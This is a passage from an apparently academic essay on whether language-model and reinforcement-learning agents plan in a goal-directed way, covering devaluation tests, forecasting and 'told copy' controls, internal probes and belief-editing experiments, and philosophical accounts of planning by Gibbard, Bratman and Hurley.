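In all these experiments, the researchers chose the goal. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let five models choose their own goals and compared them with 175 people. The models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, which its developers had trained further on psychology experiments. On each of 144 turns, the player picked one of six potions to brew and then guessed its recipe. The task ended with a surprise test on all the recipes.

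People gradually worked out a range of recipes. Most models tended to choose the same potion repeatedly, often an easy one. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B brewed their chosen potions successfully more often than people did, but their scores fell sharply in the surprise test because they had learned few of the other recipes. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception and scored almost perfectly on the potions it had been able to practise. Asking GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B to reason step by step reduced the drop somewhat but hardly changed which potions they chose.

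A model that brews the same potion a hundred times may be acting out of habit, or it may take its goal to be success on every turn, which would make repeating a working recipe sensible. Molinaro and colleagues never made a potion worthless, so their results don't distinguish between these explanations. The results do show why experimenters should make an agent use both tools during training, because otherwise it might settle on whichever tool worked first and learn nothing about the other.

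The main weakness that Momennejad and colleagues found in 2023 was in putting separate facts together. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) tested this ability in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*. They gave 11 models two facts at a time, such as that Alice has a daughter, Beth, and that Beth has a daughter, Carol, then asked about relationships the text didn't state, such as how Alice is related to Carol. Sufficiently large models answered reliably in most settings, which included age comparisons as well as family trees. They did just as well when random three-letter strings replaced the names, and altering their internal record of the relationships changed their answers predictably.

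An agent needs this ability to work out that a door it has just read about changes the value of a room two steps back. But joining two links among three people is far easier than finding a route through clusters of rooms, and none of the questions involved a reward or a choice of action. The result weakens the claim that language models can't represent how things are connected, but it doesn't show that they would now pass the revaluation tests. GPT-4's scores from 2023 are also a poor guide to how newer models would do, since these can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. None of these studies tested such a model on the two-step task or on the swapped rewards and paths.

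## Ruling out that the model is only continuing familiar text

Unlike a rat, a newer language model has probably been trained on descriptions of the tests covered so far, so it might pass all of them only by continuing familiar text. Schulz and Scheuber call this the extrapolation explanation, meaning that the model's response is simply what its training text would lead one to expect after the text it is given. The standard experiments don't control for this.

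Their main example is a 2025 study in which Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a clinical anxiety questionnaire. Its score was low when it saw only the questions, high after it read a story about a traumatic event, and in between when a relaxation text followed the story. GPT-4 may have entered a state that resembles anxiety, or it may have answered as a person in such a story would. The scores are consistent with both explanations. The same doubt arises when an agent reads that red tickets are worthless and stops earning them.

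### Rewording the test and forecasting its result

The easiest precaution is to reword the test. If a model's training text included a published test, the model may reproduce the published answers. This is unlikely if new items yield the same result. But rewording only guards against memorised answers. A model could still recognise the familiar story of a reward that loses its value, even when the test replaces the lever and pellets with photo sorting and tickets.

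Schulz and Scheuber therefore propose asking other language models to predict the result. The experimenter shows them the text that the tested model will read and tells them what the experiment will measure. If they predict the result correctly, the experiment can't show that the tested model did more than extrapolate.

The forecasts should come from at least two models made by developers other than the tested model's. A copy of the tested model could predict correctly just because it has the same weights and is answering a reworded version of the same question. Each forecasting model predicts how a person would behave and how a language model would, with the question worded several ways. The experimenter decides beforehand how close a prediction must be to the result to count as correct, and asks the forecasting models whether they already know the study.

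Schulz and Scheuber tried this on the anxiety experiment. Three models from other developers correctly predicted that scores would rise after the traumatic stories and fall after the relaxation texts, and by how much. The published result therefore doesn't favor an anxiety-like state over mere extrapolation. When the researchers reran the experiment on four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score repeatedly fell further after the relaxation texts than any forecast had predicted. They don't count this as evidence of anxiety either, because a forecast can fail for other reasons, such as sensitivity to wording. Researchers can use a repeated mismatch only to decide where to look inside the model.

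A correct forecast doesn't show that the model lacks the state, because a model that had it would give the same answers. This is a serious limitation for tests of planning, because avoiding worthless tickets is the sensible choice in the ticket task, and any forecasting model that understands the task will predict it. An anxiety questionnaire is different because nothing in it makes a high score the right answer. Making the task less familiar doesn't solve the problem. If the shop stopped accepting red tickets but a second shop began swapping each one for a blue ticket, a good forecasting model could still work out that red tickets were worth earning.

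When an agent passes a devaluation test, its behavior will thus usually match the forecast, which leaves the result inconclusive. Forecasts are more useful when an agent fails. If the forecasting models expect the agent to stop earning red tickets and it keeps earning them in run after run, extrapolation from familiar text is a less likely explanation.

### Telling a copy about the training

The forecasting models need to read what the agent read, so the method works only when the agent learned from text in its context. If rewards have trained a tendency into the agent's weights, Schulz and Scheuber recommend a *told copy*, an identical model that reads the training history as text instead of undergoing the training. The copy has either the training examples or a description of them in its context during the test.

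In the ticket task, one copy of a model might practise with the two earning tools for thousands of episodes while a second copy, the told copy, reads a record of the tool calls and their results. Both then discover that red tickets buy nothing and take the test. The table shows how to interpret each of the four possible results using Schulz and Scheuber's reasoning.

| Trained agent | Told copy | What follows |
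|---|---|---|
| stops earning red tickets | stops | reading the history is enough to produce the result, so training may have added nothing relevant |
| stops earning red tickets | carries on | training added something that the text did not |
| carries on | stops | training produced a persistence that the text did not |
| carries on | carries on | the persistence may come from reading a long record of the same calls |

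The second result needs an extra check, because a small model may be unable to use a long description. The told copy should first pass a separate task that requires using one. Even then, Schulz and Scheuber consider a told copy that behaves differently weaker evidence than a failed forecast, because the same information can affect a model differently when it is in the context than when it is in the weights.

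An experiment on people suggests comparing the two copies both when they can reason at length and when they have to act at once. Olsson and Phelps taught three groups to fear a face. One group got a shock after seeing it, one watched someone else get the shock, and one was only told that a shock would follow. All three groups showed the same fear response when they could see the face. When it appeared too briefly for them to see it consciously, the group that had only been told no longer responded. A trained agent and its told copy might likewise differ only when they have no time to reason.

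Comparing the trained agent with a told copy also doesn't rule out that training strengthened a *persona*, a character the model learned from text. For instance, rewards for careful spending might bring out a thrifty assistant who would never collect worthless tickets. To test this, the experimenter can instruct another untrained copy to play that character without giving it the training history. If this copy behaves like the trained agent, the character may explain the result.

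These controls are not yet common. Schulz and Scheuber examined 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them. None of the studies on machines trained on text measured a forecast or used a told copy.

### A proposed devaluation experiment

An experimenter can also alter the network's activity while leaving the text unchanged, so any difference in behaviour can't come from a difference in the text. But the alteration might have damaged the network, so the experimenter has to check that unrelated abilities are intact.

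Schulz and Scheuber have proposed, but not run, an experiment that combines this method with outcome devaluation to study compulsivity, the repetition of an action despite its unwanted consequences. It builds on a 2011 study by Gillan and colleagues of patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The patients learned the rewarded responses as well as healthy people did but knew less about which outcome each response earned. When they heard that some outcomes had become worthless, they kept responding for them more often than healthy people did.

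One theory is that these patients have weak goal-directed control. In a machine, this would mean a weak internal record of which response earns which outcome. The rival theory is that they have excess habit, because repetition has made their habits strong enough to override their goals. In a machine, a pathway leading directly from cue to response would be too strong. The proposed experiment has five steps:

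1. Rewards train an agent to respond to cues. One copy gets brief training and an identical copy gets extended training.
2. The experimenter makes an outcome worthless, with or without telling the agent.
3. The agent responds to the cues without feedback.
4. The experimenter checks whether the agent knows which response earns which outcome.
5. The experimenter silences the cue-to-response pathway and sees whether the agent now takes the devaluation into account.

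The two theories make different predictions for an agent that keeps responding for a worthless outcome:

| Test | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| Brief and extended training | ignores devaluation about equally after both | ignores devaluation only after extended training |
| Knowledge of outcomes | impaired | intact |
| Silencing the cue-to-response pathway | still ignores devaluation | takes devaluation into account |

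Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig propose that habits grow through repetition alone. Their theory makes the same predictions here as the excess-habit explanation, so this experiment couldn't distinguish between the two.

Extrapolation from familiar text could explain the results of the first two tests. Many texts describe how long practice turns an action into a habit, so forecasting models may predict the excess-habit results. In that case, the results would not support the excess-habit theory. A result that contradicts a theory would still count against it, regardless of the forecasts. Silencing is the most informative test because it changes the network rather than the text.

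Silencing requires an agent whose habit and goal-directed pathways researchers can tell apart, which they rarely can in current networks. Moskovitz and colleagues built a two-network agent that is an exception, but it had never read any text, so there was no need to rule out that it was continuing familiar text.

An agent that matched all the predictions for weak goal-directed control would show that such a weakness is enough to produce compulsive responding in that agent, but not that patients have the same weakness. An agent could also match the predictions because reward had strengthened its responses without the agent learning what those responses produce.

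This experiment is designed to explain why an agent fails a devaluation test. To find out why an agent passes, an experimenter could reverse the last step by silencing the agent's record of which response earns which outcome. If the agent relied on that record to avoid the worthless outcome, it should no longer be able to single out the response that earns that outcome.

### Implanting a false belief

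Changing an agent's internal record of a fact can reveal more than suppressing that record. To test the combination condition, only a factual belief should change. Telling the agent a new fact is an imperfect test because the agent may take the sentence as an instruction. Changing the internal record instead leaves the instructions and the rest of the text the same. An agent that meets the condition should then switch to whatever action would make sense if the false fact were true. This is the most direct test of the condition, provided that the change affects only the belief.

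Qin and colleagues have shown that researchers can implant simple false beliefs in a language model. As the model reads, it stores *keys* and *values* for each word or part of a word. As it reads on, the keys determine which earlier items it draws on, and the values supply the information. The team searched for the keys and values that linked people's names to their places in a family. In one model, about 1% of all the keys and values was enough to support its answers.

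In the earlier example, Alice has a daughter, Beth, who has a daughter, Carol. After the model had read about this family, the researchers replaced some of the values it had stored for Alice with values from a text about another family, in which Daisy had Alice's place. When they then asked who Beth's mother was, the model answered Daisy, but when they asked who Alice's daughter was, it still answered Beth.

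No consistent family tree fits both answers, so familiar text seems unlikely to have led to them. But Qin and colleagues had predicted this pattern, because they thought the model used different stored links to answer the two questions. Similar changes had predictable effects in most of the other tasks and models. The researchers suspect the exceptions arose because the models had also stored the information elsewhere.

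The researchers also tested when a model joins two facts. They took its internal activity for the second sentence of a text in which Beth was Alice's mother and inserted it into a text in which Beth was Alice's daughter. If the model had already worked out Carol's relation to Alice while reading, its answers should have matched the first text. They mostly matched the second. The model apparently stored each link separately and joined them when a question required it. A planner works in a similar way, whereas a successor representation stores predictions that already span several steps. Some answers about family trees didn't fit this pattern, so the models may sometimes join facts in advance.

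But the models never had to act on these beliefs. All the tasks required a one-word answer, either a name or "yes", "no" or "unknown". The results show that an implanted belief can change a model's answers, but a model could use a stored fact to answer questions and still not use it to choose actions.

An experimenter could extend the method to the ticket task. Suppose the agent has learned that "sort photos" earns red tickets, "tag recordings" earns blue ones, and only blue tickets buy pages. The experimenter swaps the agent's stored links, so that "sort photos" is now linked to blue tickets and "tag recordings" to red ones. If the agent combines these links with the tickets' value, it should switch to sorting photos, even though the text in its context is unchanged.

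Separate copies of the altered agent should answer both "which ticket does sorting photos earn?" and "which tool earns blue tickets?", because the false belief about Beth's mother affected answers to questions asked in only one direction. The agent should also still prefer a free blue ticket to a free red one, which would show that the alteration hasn't changed its goal. Altering an irrelevant link should not change its choice of tool.

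### Finding a map and a plan inside an agent

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that did have to act. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square in a grid with walls. At each step, it read a text version of the whole grid, reasoned about it and chose one of four directions. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open spaces to mazes.

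The agent made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the agent doesn't seem to have relied on a preference for particular directions. In a version with a locked door, it always fetched the key and reached the goal.

When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. In another version, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The agent picked up that key in 67% of runs. The researchers suspect that the agent had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If they are right, familiar text can influence an agent's actions even while it pursues a different goal fairly successfully.

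The researchers then trained probes on the agent's internal activity just before it began to reason and again just before it gave its answer. They trained one probe to reconstruct the grid. Using the activity from before reasoning, it identified the contents of about 75% of squares correctly. It often got walls wrong, but its top predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were, on average, less than two squares off. Its accuracy fell to about 60% when it used the activity from after reasoning.

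Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves. It got the first move right 42% of the time before reasoning and 66% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. For sequences of five moves or more, it did better before reasoning, though it got all of the first five right only 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the agent's internal activity away from the layout and longer routes and towards the next move.

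To keep the probe from solving the maze itself, the researchers made it predict all ten moves at once, so it couldn't use its own first moves to guess the rest. If the probe were finding the route on its own, one would expect a larger probe to predict better, but making it larger didn't consistently improve its predictions.

Arghal and colleagues also checked whether moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the grid that the probe had reconstructed. On average, 58% were. Some mistakes may therefore have come from planning with an inaccurate map. But in an open area, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so an unplanned move could easily be right in the reconstructed grid by chance. Consistent with this, the match was closest in grids with few walls. Overall, the agent's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one.

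### Why decoding doesn't show use

A probe shows that a network's activity contains some information, but not that the network uses it to choose an action. For example, the goal's location might leave a trace in a part of the network that has no influence on the agent's next move. The probe for the player's own path in Sokoban may have mostly detected this kind of trace.

The ten-move prediction has another weakness. The agent received only the current grid at each step, so it could not carry a plan from one step to the next and had to choose each move afresh. Its first few moves may have been predictable just because the layout favoured one route.

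Arghal and colleagues tested whether the agent used the information by copying its internal activity from one 7 × 7 grid into its processing of another. The two grids in each pair differed in the position of the agent or the goal and required different moves. Copying a single layer didn't change the agent's move in any of 456 runs, even at the places where the probes had read the map. Copying all layers at once did change the move when it was done where the agent read the grid or just before it gave its answer. In a control where both grids called for the same move, the copying never changed it, so the procedure hadn't simply disrupted the agent.

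The failure of the single-layer changes doesn't prove that the agent ignored the map. The researchers think the relevant information is spread across layers, in which case the unaltered layers could have preserved the original choice. Qin and colleagues similarly found that the keys and values they had selected were sometimes enough for a model to answer correctly, but that all the others were also enough on their own.

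An experimenter can alter more of the network until the action changes, but the result becomes less informative. Copying every layer's activity for the whole grid is almost the same as showing the agent a different grid, which would obviously change its move. The most useful alteration is therefore the smallest one that changes a single belief everywhere the network stores it.

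## Whether passing the tests shows what Gibbard requires

Suppose an agent has passed all the tests so far, with controls that make it unlikely that it is just continuing familiar text. The strength of this evidence for a planning state depends on the four conditions drawn from Gibbard's texts. The table shows what passing each test contributes to that evidence.

| Test | Combination | Open-endedness | Contingency | Exclusion |
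|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome devaluation | only if the value changes through a belief | no | no | no |
| Contingency degradation | yes, for beliefs about what the action causes | no | no | no |
| Two-step task | weakly, since habits can imitate it | no | no | no |
| Transition revaluation | yes, for beliefs about later steps | no | no | no |
| Implanted false belief | yes, if the agent acts on the belief | only if repeated over many subjects | no | no |
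| Decoding and altering a plan | partly, if the plan changes when the facts do | no | no | partly, if conflicting routes suppress each other |

The combination condition requires a change in belief with everything else held constant, but devaluation changes what a rat wants. So of the two classic tests, only contingency degradation bears directly on this condition, and only for beliefs about what the action causes. The free food must also arrive while the lever is absent, because otherwise an agent that merely keeps scores can pass.

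Some devaluation tests do change a belief. In the ticket task, the agent wants translated pages throughout, but it learns that the shop no longer accepts red tickets for them. If an outcome is valuable only as a means to something else, devaluing it tests whether the agent combines its goal with a new belief about what the outcome is good for. An experimenter testing the combination condition should therefore devalue an outcome of this kind.

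### Two programs that pass

A hypothetical courier program finds routes by searching a map. A delivered parcel is worth 10 points, whoever delivers it, and each minute of driving subtracts 1. The route over the bridge takes 4 minutes and scores 6, while the route through the ford takes 7 minutes and scores 3. If the bridge closes and the program's map is updated to match, the program takes the ford, so it passes transition revaluation. If it receives information that another van will deliver the parcel anyway, it passes contingency degradation by staying at the depot, which scores 10, while driving over the bridge scores 6.

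The program meets the combination condition for facts about roads and deliveries. But it can't respond to the news that the parcel contains spoiled meat, because its model doesn't represent what parcels contain and its reward for a delivery is fixed. It can work out a route from a junction other than the one it is at, which is a minimal kind of hypothetical planning, but it can't represent a driver who wants something other than delivered parcels. It also doesn't commit itself to anything, because it searches again from scratch at each junction and no earlier decision limits what it can choose next.

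A network in a maze with a red door and a blue door could be trained to turn left when its input contains the label "red" and right when it contains "blue". If an experimenter devalues the red door by changing the label to "blue", the network will turn right, as a goal-directed agent would. But it does so without predicting anything, and if the doors change places while the label stays the same, it goes to the wrong one. It passes this version of devaluation without meeting any of the four conditions.

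If the courier program had an adjustable price for each delivery, it would pass the devaluation test as well as the degradation test. It still could not use news about spoiled meat, and it would have no view about what another driver should do and no commitments. Passing both tests is therefore not sufficient for a planning state.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin, who works on reinforcement learning and agency, holds that model-based control matters for acting for reasons, and comparing the two programs gives his position some support. The courier program drives because of what it calculates driving would achieve, which is at least a candidate for a reason, whereas the network in the maze only reacts to a label. But an agent could act for reasons without planning in Gibbard's sense, so Butlin's position is compatible with the argument that passing the tests doesn't show what Gibbard requires.

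In *Making sense of animals*, the philosopher Susan Hurley adds the requirement that an agent's reasons leave room for mistakes, which even flexible control may not meet. A thermostat adjusts its output to reach a target under varying conditions, but it doesn't act for reasons, because nothing in how it works distinguishes pursuing one target badly from pursuing a different target well. Hurley thinks the possibility of mistakes requires both a more complex control system and a history that gives the system a function, as evolution does for animals.

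Even if training can play the role of evolution here, it may not settle what an agent is seeking. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had always found it at the end of the level during training, so this history doesn't establish whether the agent was seeking the coin and made a mistake, or was successfully seeking the end of the level.

### Does goal-directed control need concepts?

An agent that meets the open-endedness condition can use new information on any relevant subject, including combinations of facts it has never encountered. The easiest explanation of this ability would be that the agent thinks with concepts. Shea, Krug and Tobler (2008) conclude in *Conceptual representations in goal-directed decision making* that goal-directed control does not need concepts.

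They use "concept" to mean a part of a thought that the thinker can reuse in other thoughts, as a speaker reuses words in different sentences. They compare thinking without concepts to a restaurant where customers order by number. On the waiter's slip, 142 means Sichuan beef with rice, and 147 means beef in oyster sauce with noodles. Each number is a complete instruction that the chef can follow, but no part of either number stands for beef, so the slip doesn't show the chef how many portions of beef to get.

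The same difference affects what an agent can learn. Someone who notices that a particular oak is golden-brown and finds acorns under it can look under other golden-brown trees, or return to the same oak when it is bare. An animal with a single unstructured symbol for "this oak when golden-brown" learns only about that oak in that state. But it can still search there because it wants acorns and expects to find them, so its search can be goal-directed.

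Shea and colleagues use this idea to explain incentive learning, in particular why a thirsty rat often has to drink sugar solution before it prefers the action that earns the solution. A person could recognise the solution as a liquid and use what they know about liquids. If the rat represents the solution only as a whole, it has nothing to connect the solution with drinks in general.

In an experiment by Shipley and Colwill, however, rats adjusted without this experience. Shea and colleagues point out that these rats received an 8% sugar solution, which is closer to water than the 20% solution in the earlier work, and that the rats may have learned outside the laboratory that it quenched thirst. They therefore present the claim that animals' goal-directed control works without concepts as a hypothesis to test.

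With enough separate symbols, an agent without concepts could generalise as widely as one with them, so an experimenter can't tell whether an agent has concepts just by seeing how widely it generalises. For 20 people who may each have any of 30 properties, an agent without concepts would need 600 symbols, one for each possible fact, whereas an agent with concepts would need only 50, one for each person and each property. But if the experimenter keeps introducing new people and properties, the number of separate symbols needed soon becomes implausibly large.

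Shea and colleagues suggest a more revealing test, which is whether a monkey can collect several pieces of information about an individual at different times and combine them only later, when it has a use for them. Success would indicate that the monkey had a concept of that individual, while failure would be only weak evidence that it lacked one. They also recommend looking for evidence of the mechanism, for example by checking whether brain areas that process grammar are active when people make goal-directed decisions.

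### Reasons that stay in one domain

Hurley reaches a similar conclusion by considering how reasons can be tied to particular contexts. She thinks animals may have "islands of practical rationality", contexts in which they can flexibly combine ends with information about means, though they can't do so elsewhere. For example, a monkey that has seen A dominate B, and B dominate C, might infer that A dominates C and use this in pursuing various goals. But if the same monkey knew that tree A has more fruit than tree B, and B more than C, it might be unable to infer that A has more than C. Hurley presents this example only as a possibility, but she also discusses actual experiments.

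In one experiment, Sarah Boysen offered the chimpanzee Sheba two dishes of sweets. Sheba got the sweets in the dish she did *not* point to, and another chimpanzee got the rest. She kept pointing to the fuller dish, although this left her with less. When Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals Sheba already knew, Sheba immediately began to choose the smaller number. When the sweets returned, she again pointed to the fuller dish.

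Sheba may have understood the rule but been unable to stop herself from pointing at the sweets. A later experiment with five chimpanzees gives some evidence against this. Some of its pairs had real sweets in one dish and a numeral in the other, which should be especially tempting. Three chimpanzees did as well on these mixed pairs as on pairs of numerals, while the other two performed at chance. Hurley cautiously suggests that the numerals made reasons available to the animals that the sweets did not.

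An experimenter who tested Sheba only with numerals would have concluded that she had a general ability to adjust her choices to their consequences, while one who used only sweets would have concluded that she lacked it. Similarly, an artificial agent could meet the combination condition for routes and prices while ignoring equally relevant facts about people. It might still act for reasons of its own, as Hurley thinks animals do, but it would lack the openness to new information that a planning state requires.

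People have blind spots too. In a well-known task, they see four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, and must check whether every card with D on one side has 3 on the other. They should turn over D and 7, but 90–95% choose D alone or D and 3. People do much better when the rule is that anyone who takes a benefit must meet some requirement. Hurley replies that people have general conceptual abilities but don't always exercise them, and that what people say is evidence of these abilities. For the same reason, isolated failures don't show that an agent violates the open-endedness condition. It would be stronger evidence if the agent's abilities were persistently limited to certain subjects.

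### Do language models do better than rats?

Language models have an advantage because anyone can give them information on any subject in a sentence. A rat usually has to taste the sugar solution while thirsty to learn that it is a drink, but a model can read this.

A model can read sentences made of reusable words without having internal representations made of reusable parts. But Qin and colleagues found that the model stored separate links between people in a family, and that replacing one person in a link changed its answers predictably. This is the kind of internal evidence that Shea and colleagues recommend. It makes it less plausible that the model uses one symbol for each complete fact, at least for the relations that Qin and colleagues studied.

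Language models, then, probably take in new facts better than rats do. It is less clear that they *act* on those facts equally well in every domain. GPT-4 chose like a planner in the two-step task but got lost among clusters of rooms. Claude 3.5 Haiku applied its new goal to the stocks it bought but not to those it already held. These models are older, and the results may not hold for newer ones, but they show why experimenters should test actions in several domains and not rely on answers to questions.

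The ticket task could serve this purpose. Before each test, the agent would read one piece of news that makes blue tickets useless without mentioning tickets or tools. The translator accepts blue tickets, so the news might be that she has gone on a long pilgrimage or that a flood has ruined her dictionaries. Other copies of the agent would read news on the same subject that doesn't affect whether blue tickets are useful, such as that a neighbour has gone on the pilgrimage. If 34 of 40 relevant items and 3 of 40 irrelevant ones changed the choice of tool, the score would be 0.85 − 0.075 = 0.775.

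The experimenter should draw the news from many subjects and score each subject separately, because a high average could hide one on which the agent never adjusts. The experimenter should also ask separate copies of the agent whether the translator can still do the work, since an agent that missed this implication has nothing new to combine with its goal.

### What a plan adds to belief and desire

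An agent might use news on every subject and still decide everything at the last moment, like the courier program. According to the philosopher Michael Bratman, deciding this way would leave out much of what is distinctive about plans. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, he treats an intention for the future as a commitment that shapes what the agent thinks about and does in the meantime, and he rejects the idea that an intention is just a belief and a desire standing in the right relation to an action.

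People need such commitments because thinking takes time and because they have to coordinate with others and with their own later actions. Someone who intends to fly home on Sunday can arrange for her husband to meet her at the airport. The arrangement only works if she doesn't keep reconsidering when to fly. Bratman therefore regards resistance to reconsideration as a defining feature of intention. In his *planning theory of acting together*, he writes that "not all goal-directed agents are planning agents".

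The resistance sometimes persists when the agent learns something new. Suppose a man has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert, and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than he expected. He might choose the concert if he reconsidered, but reconsidering takes effort. He might have to find out whether there are still seats, work out how to get there and change his dinner arrangements. If switching would gain him 2 units of value and reconsidering would lose him 3, he does better to go in, but reconsidering is worth it if switching would gain him 5.

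He can't do this calculation each time, since that would itself be a kind of reconsideration. Bratman argues that people instead rely on "habits of reconsideration", which determine when they notice a problem and reopen a question. Sticking to a plan without thinking can be reasonable if the habit behind it serves the agent well in the long run. No such habit is perfectly tuned, so a reasonable planner will sometimes miss a change that was worth responding to.

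Bratman has discussed Gibbard's theory in print at least twice, in a symposium contribution, *Thinking How to Live and the Restriction Problem* (2006), and in a comment on Gibbard's Tanner Lectures, published with them in *Reconciling our aims* (2008). Gibbard replied both times, and he describes his symposium reply as answering objections to his talk of "plans".

In the lectures, Gibbard makes the fairly modest claim that judgements about what is warranted are "something like plans". He admits that talk of planning one's feelings sounds artificial, since nobody can choose what to feel, but he holds that judging that resentment would be unwarranted works much like planning not to resent.

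The two kinds of state still differ. Someone who merely picks one of two equally good options has an intention in Bratman's sense, but not a judgement that they ought to take that option. Someone who judges what Hume ought to have believed makes a normative judgement that will never control their own actions. Evidence that an agent sticks to its decisions therefore supports the claim that it has intentions, but only indirectly supports the claim that it makes judgements about what to do. To test the second claim, the experimenter also needs to know whether the agent preferred the option or just picked it.

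### When a planner fails the test

Stable plans make devaluation tests harder to interpret. An agent that carries on after an outcome has lost some of its value may be acting out of habit, or it may be following a plan that it doesn't think worth reconsidering. In the second case, the agent is acting on its plan, and any habit it has determines when it reconsiders that plan.

People also carry out plans by routine. A woman who has decided to take a pill every morning soon does it without thinking. When her doctor tells her to stop, she agrees, but she takes the pill the next morning anyway. On that trial she fails a devaluation test. Yet she had been carrying out a settled plan by routine for months, and she now has a plan to stop, which she would act on if anyone interrupted her. So an agent can have a plan without passing the test on every trial.

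Someone could make the same excuse for any agent, whatever the result, so an experimenter needs further tests in which having a plan changes what the agent does. The table gives the expected results for an agent that carries out a settled plan by routine and for an agent with only a habit.

| Change | Plan carried out by routine | Habit alone |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome loses a little of its value | carries on | carries on |
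| The outcome loses all its value | usually stops once the agent notices | carries on |
| The usual action stops working, but the outcome is still good | looks for another means | repeats the usual action until it weakens |
| A later step becomes impossible | stops preparing | keeps preparing |
| Someone asks the agent to think again | usually changes its later actions too | carries on |

The third row is especially useful because stability and habit lead to different actions. If the pill bottle won't open, a woman who plans to take the pill will look for pliers or call the pharmacy. A habit of twisting the cap doesn't include those alternatives. The experimenter should choose an obstacle that the agent hasn't met in training, since the agent could have a separate habit for dealing with a familiar one.

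The test in the last row needs care with a language model, which may treat a request to think again as a hint that it is doing something wrong. The experimenter should therefore make the same request of copies that are doing the right thing. If they change course as often as the others, the agent is responding to the request rather than reconsidering the facts. The experimenter should then watch the next twenty trials without repeating the request. A planner may slip once or twice, as the woman might with her pill, but it should usually stick to its new decision.

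### Deciding for somebody else

The tests so far don't address the contingency condition, because in all of them the agent chooses for itself in the situation it is in. An agent must do more than predict its own behaviour to settle what to do in a hypothetical situation it might face itself. One check is to ask the agent what to do if the shop ever stops taking both colours of ticket, and later put it in that situation. Its action should match its answer, and if someone points out a flaw in the answer beforehand, the action should change accordingly.

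Planning for another agent's situation is a harder case. On Gibbard's view, when Sherlock Holmes thinks about what his landlady Mrs Hudson should do, he plans what to do in the case of being her. Ayars (2022), in *Deciding for Others*, objects that this gets the subject of the judgement wrong, since someone who thinks Mary should leave her marriage is thinking about Mary, not about themselves.

Ayars also argues that Gibbard can't explain disagreement. If one friend plans to leave in the case of being Mary, and another plans to stay in that case, each has a plan for their own conduct. They needn't disagree, just as two people needn't disagree when one plans to go to the beach and the other plans to stay at home. Gibbard includes the person's identity in the situation to prevent this, but Ayars thinks this fails because each plan is still about what the planner is to do.

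On her alternative, to judge that Mary should leave is to decide, *for Mary*, that she leave. People make such decisions whenever someone lets another person settle a question for them. The decision succeeds when it guides the person it is for. It needn't move the person who makes it, which would explain why somebody can think that a stranger should leave her husband without doing anything to help.

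An experiment could also use delegation. Suppose an agent earns blue tickets because its shop accepts only blue. Its colleague's shop accepts only red, but the colleague keeps earning blue tickets out of habit. The experimenter asks the agent to predict the colleague's next call, then lets it choose the colleague's next twenty calls.

The correct prediction is that the colleague will earn blue tickets. An agent that repeats its own habit would also choose blue for the colleague, and so would one that confuses deciding with predicting. Only an agent that works out what to do in the colleague's situation should choose red. The agent's choice determines what the colleague does, so its answer is more than a statement about what somebody ought to do. The colleague may not know about the shop, so the experimenter has to specify whether the agent should use its own information or the colleague's.

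Gibbard and Ayars would both expect the agent to choose red, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between their views. The experiment would also be too easy if the instructions stated which colour the colleague needs. The agent should discover this from what the shop returns, as in the ticket task.

### Whether one plan rules out another

The research on Sokoban provides some evidence for the exclusion condition. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues examined, stronger routes suppressed conflicting ones, and an obstacle erased the last steps of a route that led to it. These exclusions occur between possible plans before the network moves, so they don't show whether a decision about one matter limits later decisions about another.

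Bratman gives an example of such a limit. He intends to fly home on Sunday evening and has to get to the airport. An afternoon limousine would get him there, but he already plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules out the limousine without weighing it against a taxi or a bus.

An experimenter could give an agent a delivery van to manage over several days. On Monday the agent decides to send the van to the harbour on Thursday morning. On Tuesday it has to arrange a trip to the quarry, and the cheapest slot is also on Thursday morning. In other runs, the record contains only a wish to visit the harbour. If the agent takes the cheapest slot in 90% of the runs with only a wish but in 10% of the runs with a decision, the decision has excluded a conflicting plan. The booking tool must accept double bookings, because otherwise the tool itself would prevent the conflict.

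Exclusion by belief needs a separate test. On Wednesday, half the copies that decided to visit the harbour learn that a landslide has blocked the only road there until the following week, and the other half learn that it has blocked a road they don't need. Bratman holds that nobody can rationally intend to do what they believe they can't do, so the first group has to reconsider the visit, however stable its plans normally are. Besides cancelling the van, the agent should stop trying to hire someone to unload it and treat the cheap slot on Thursday as available again for the quarry.
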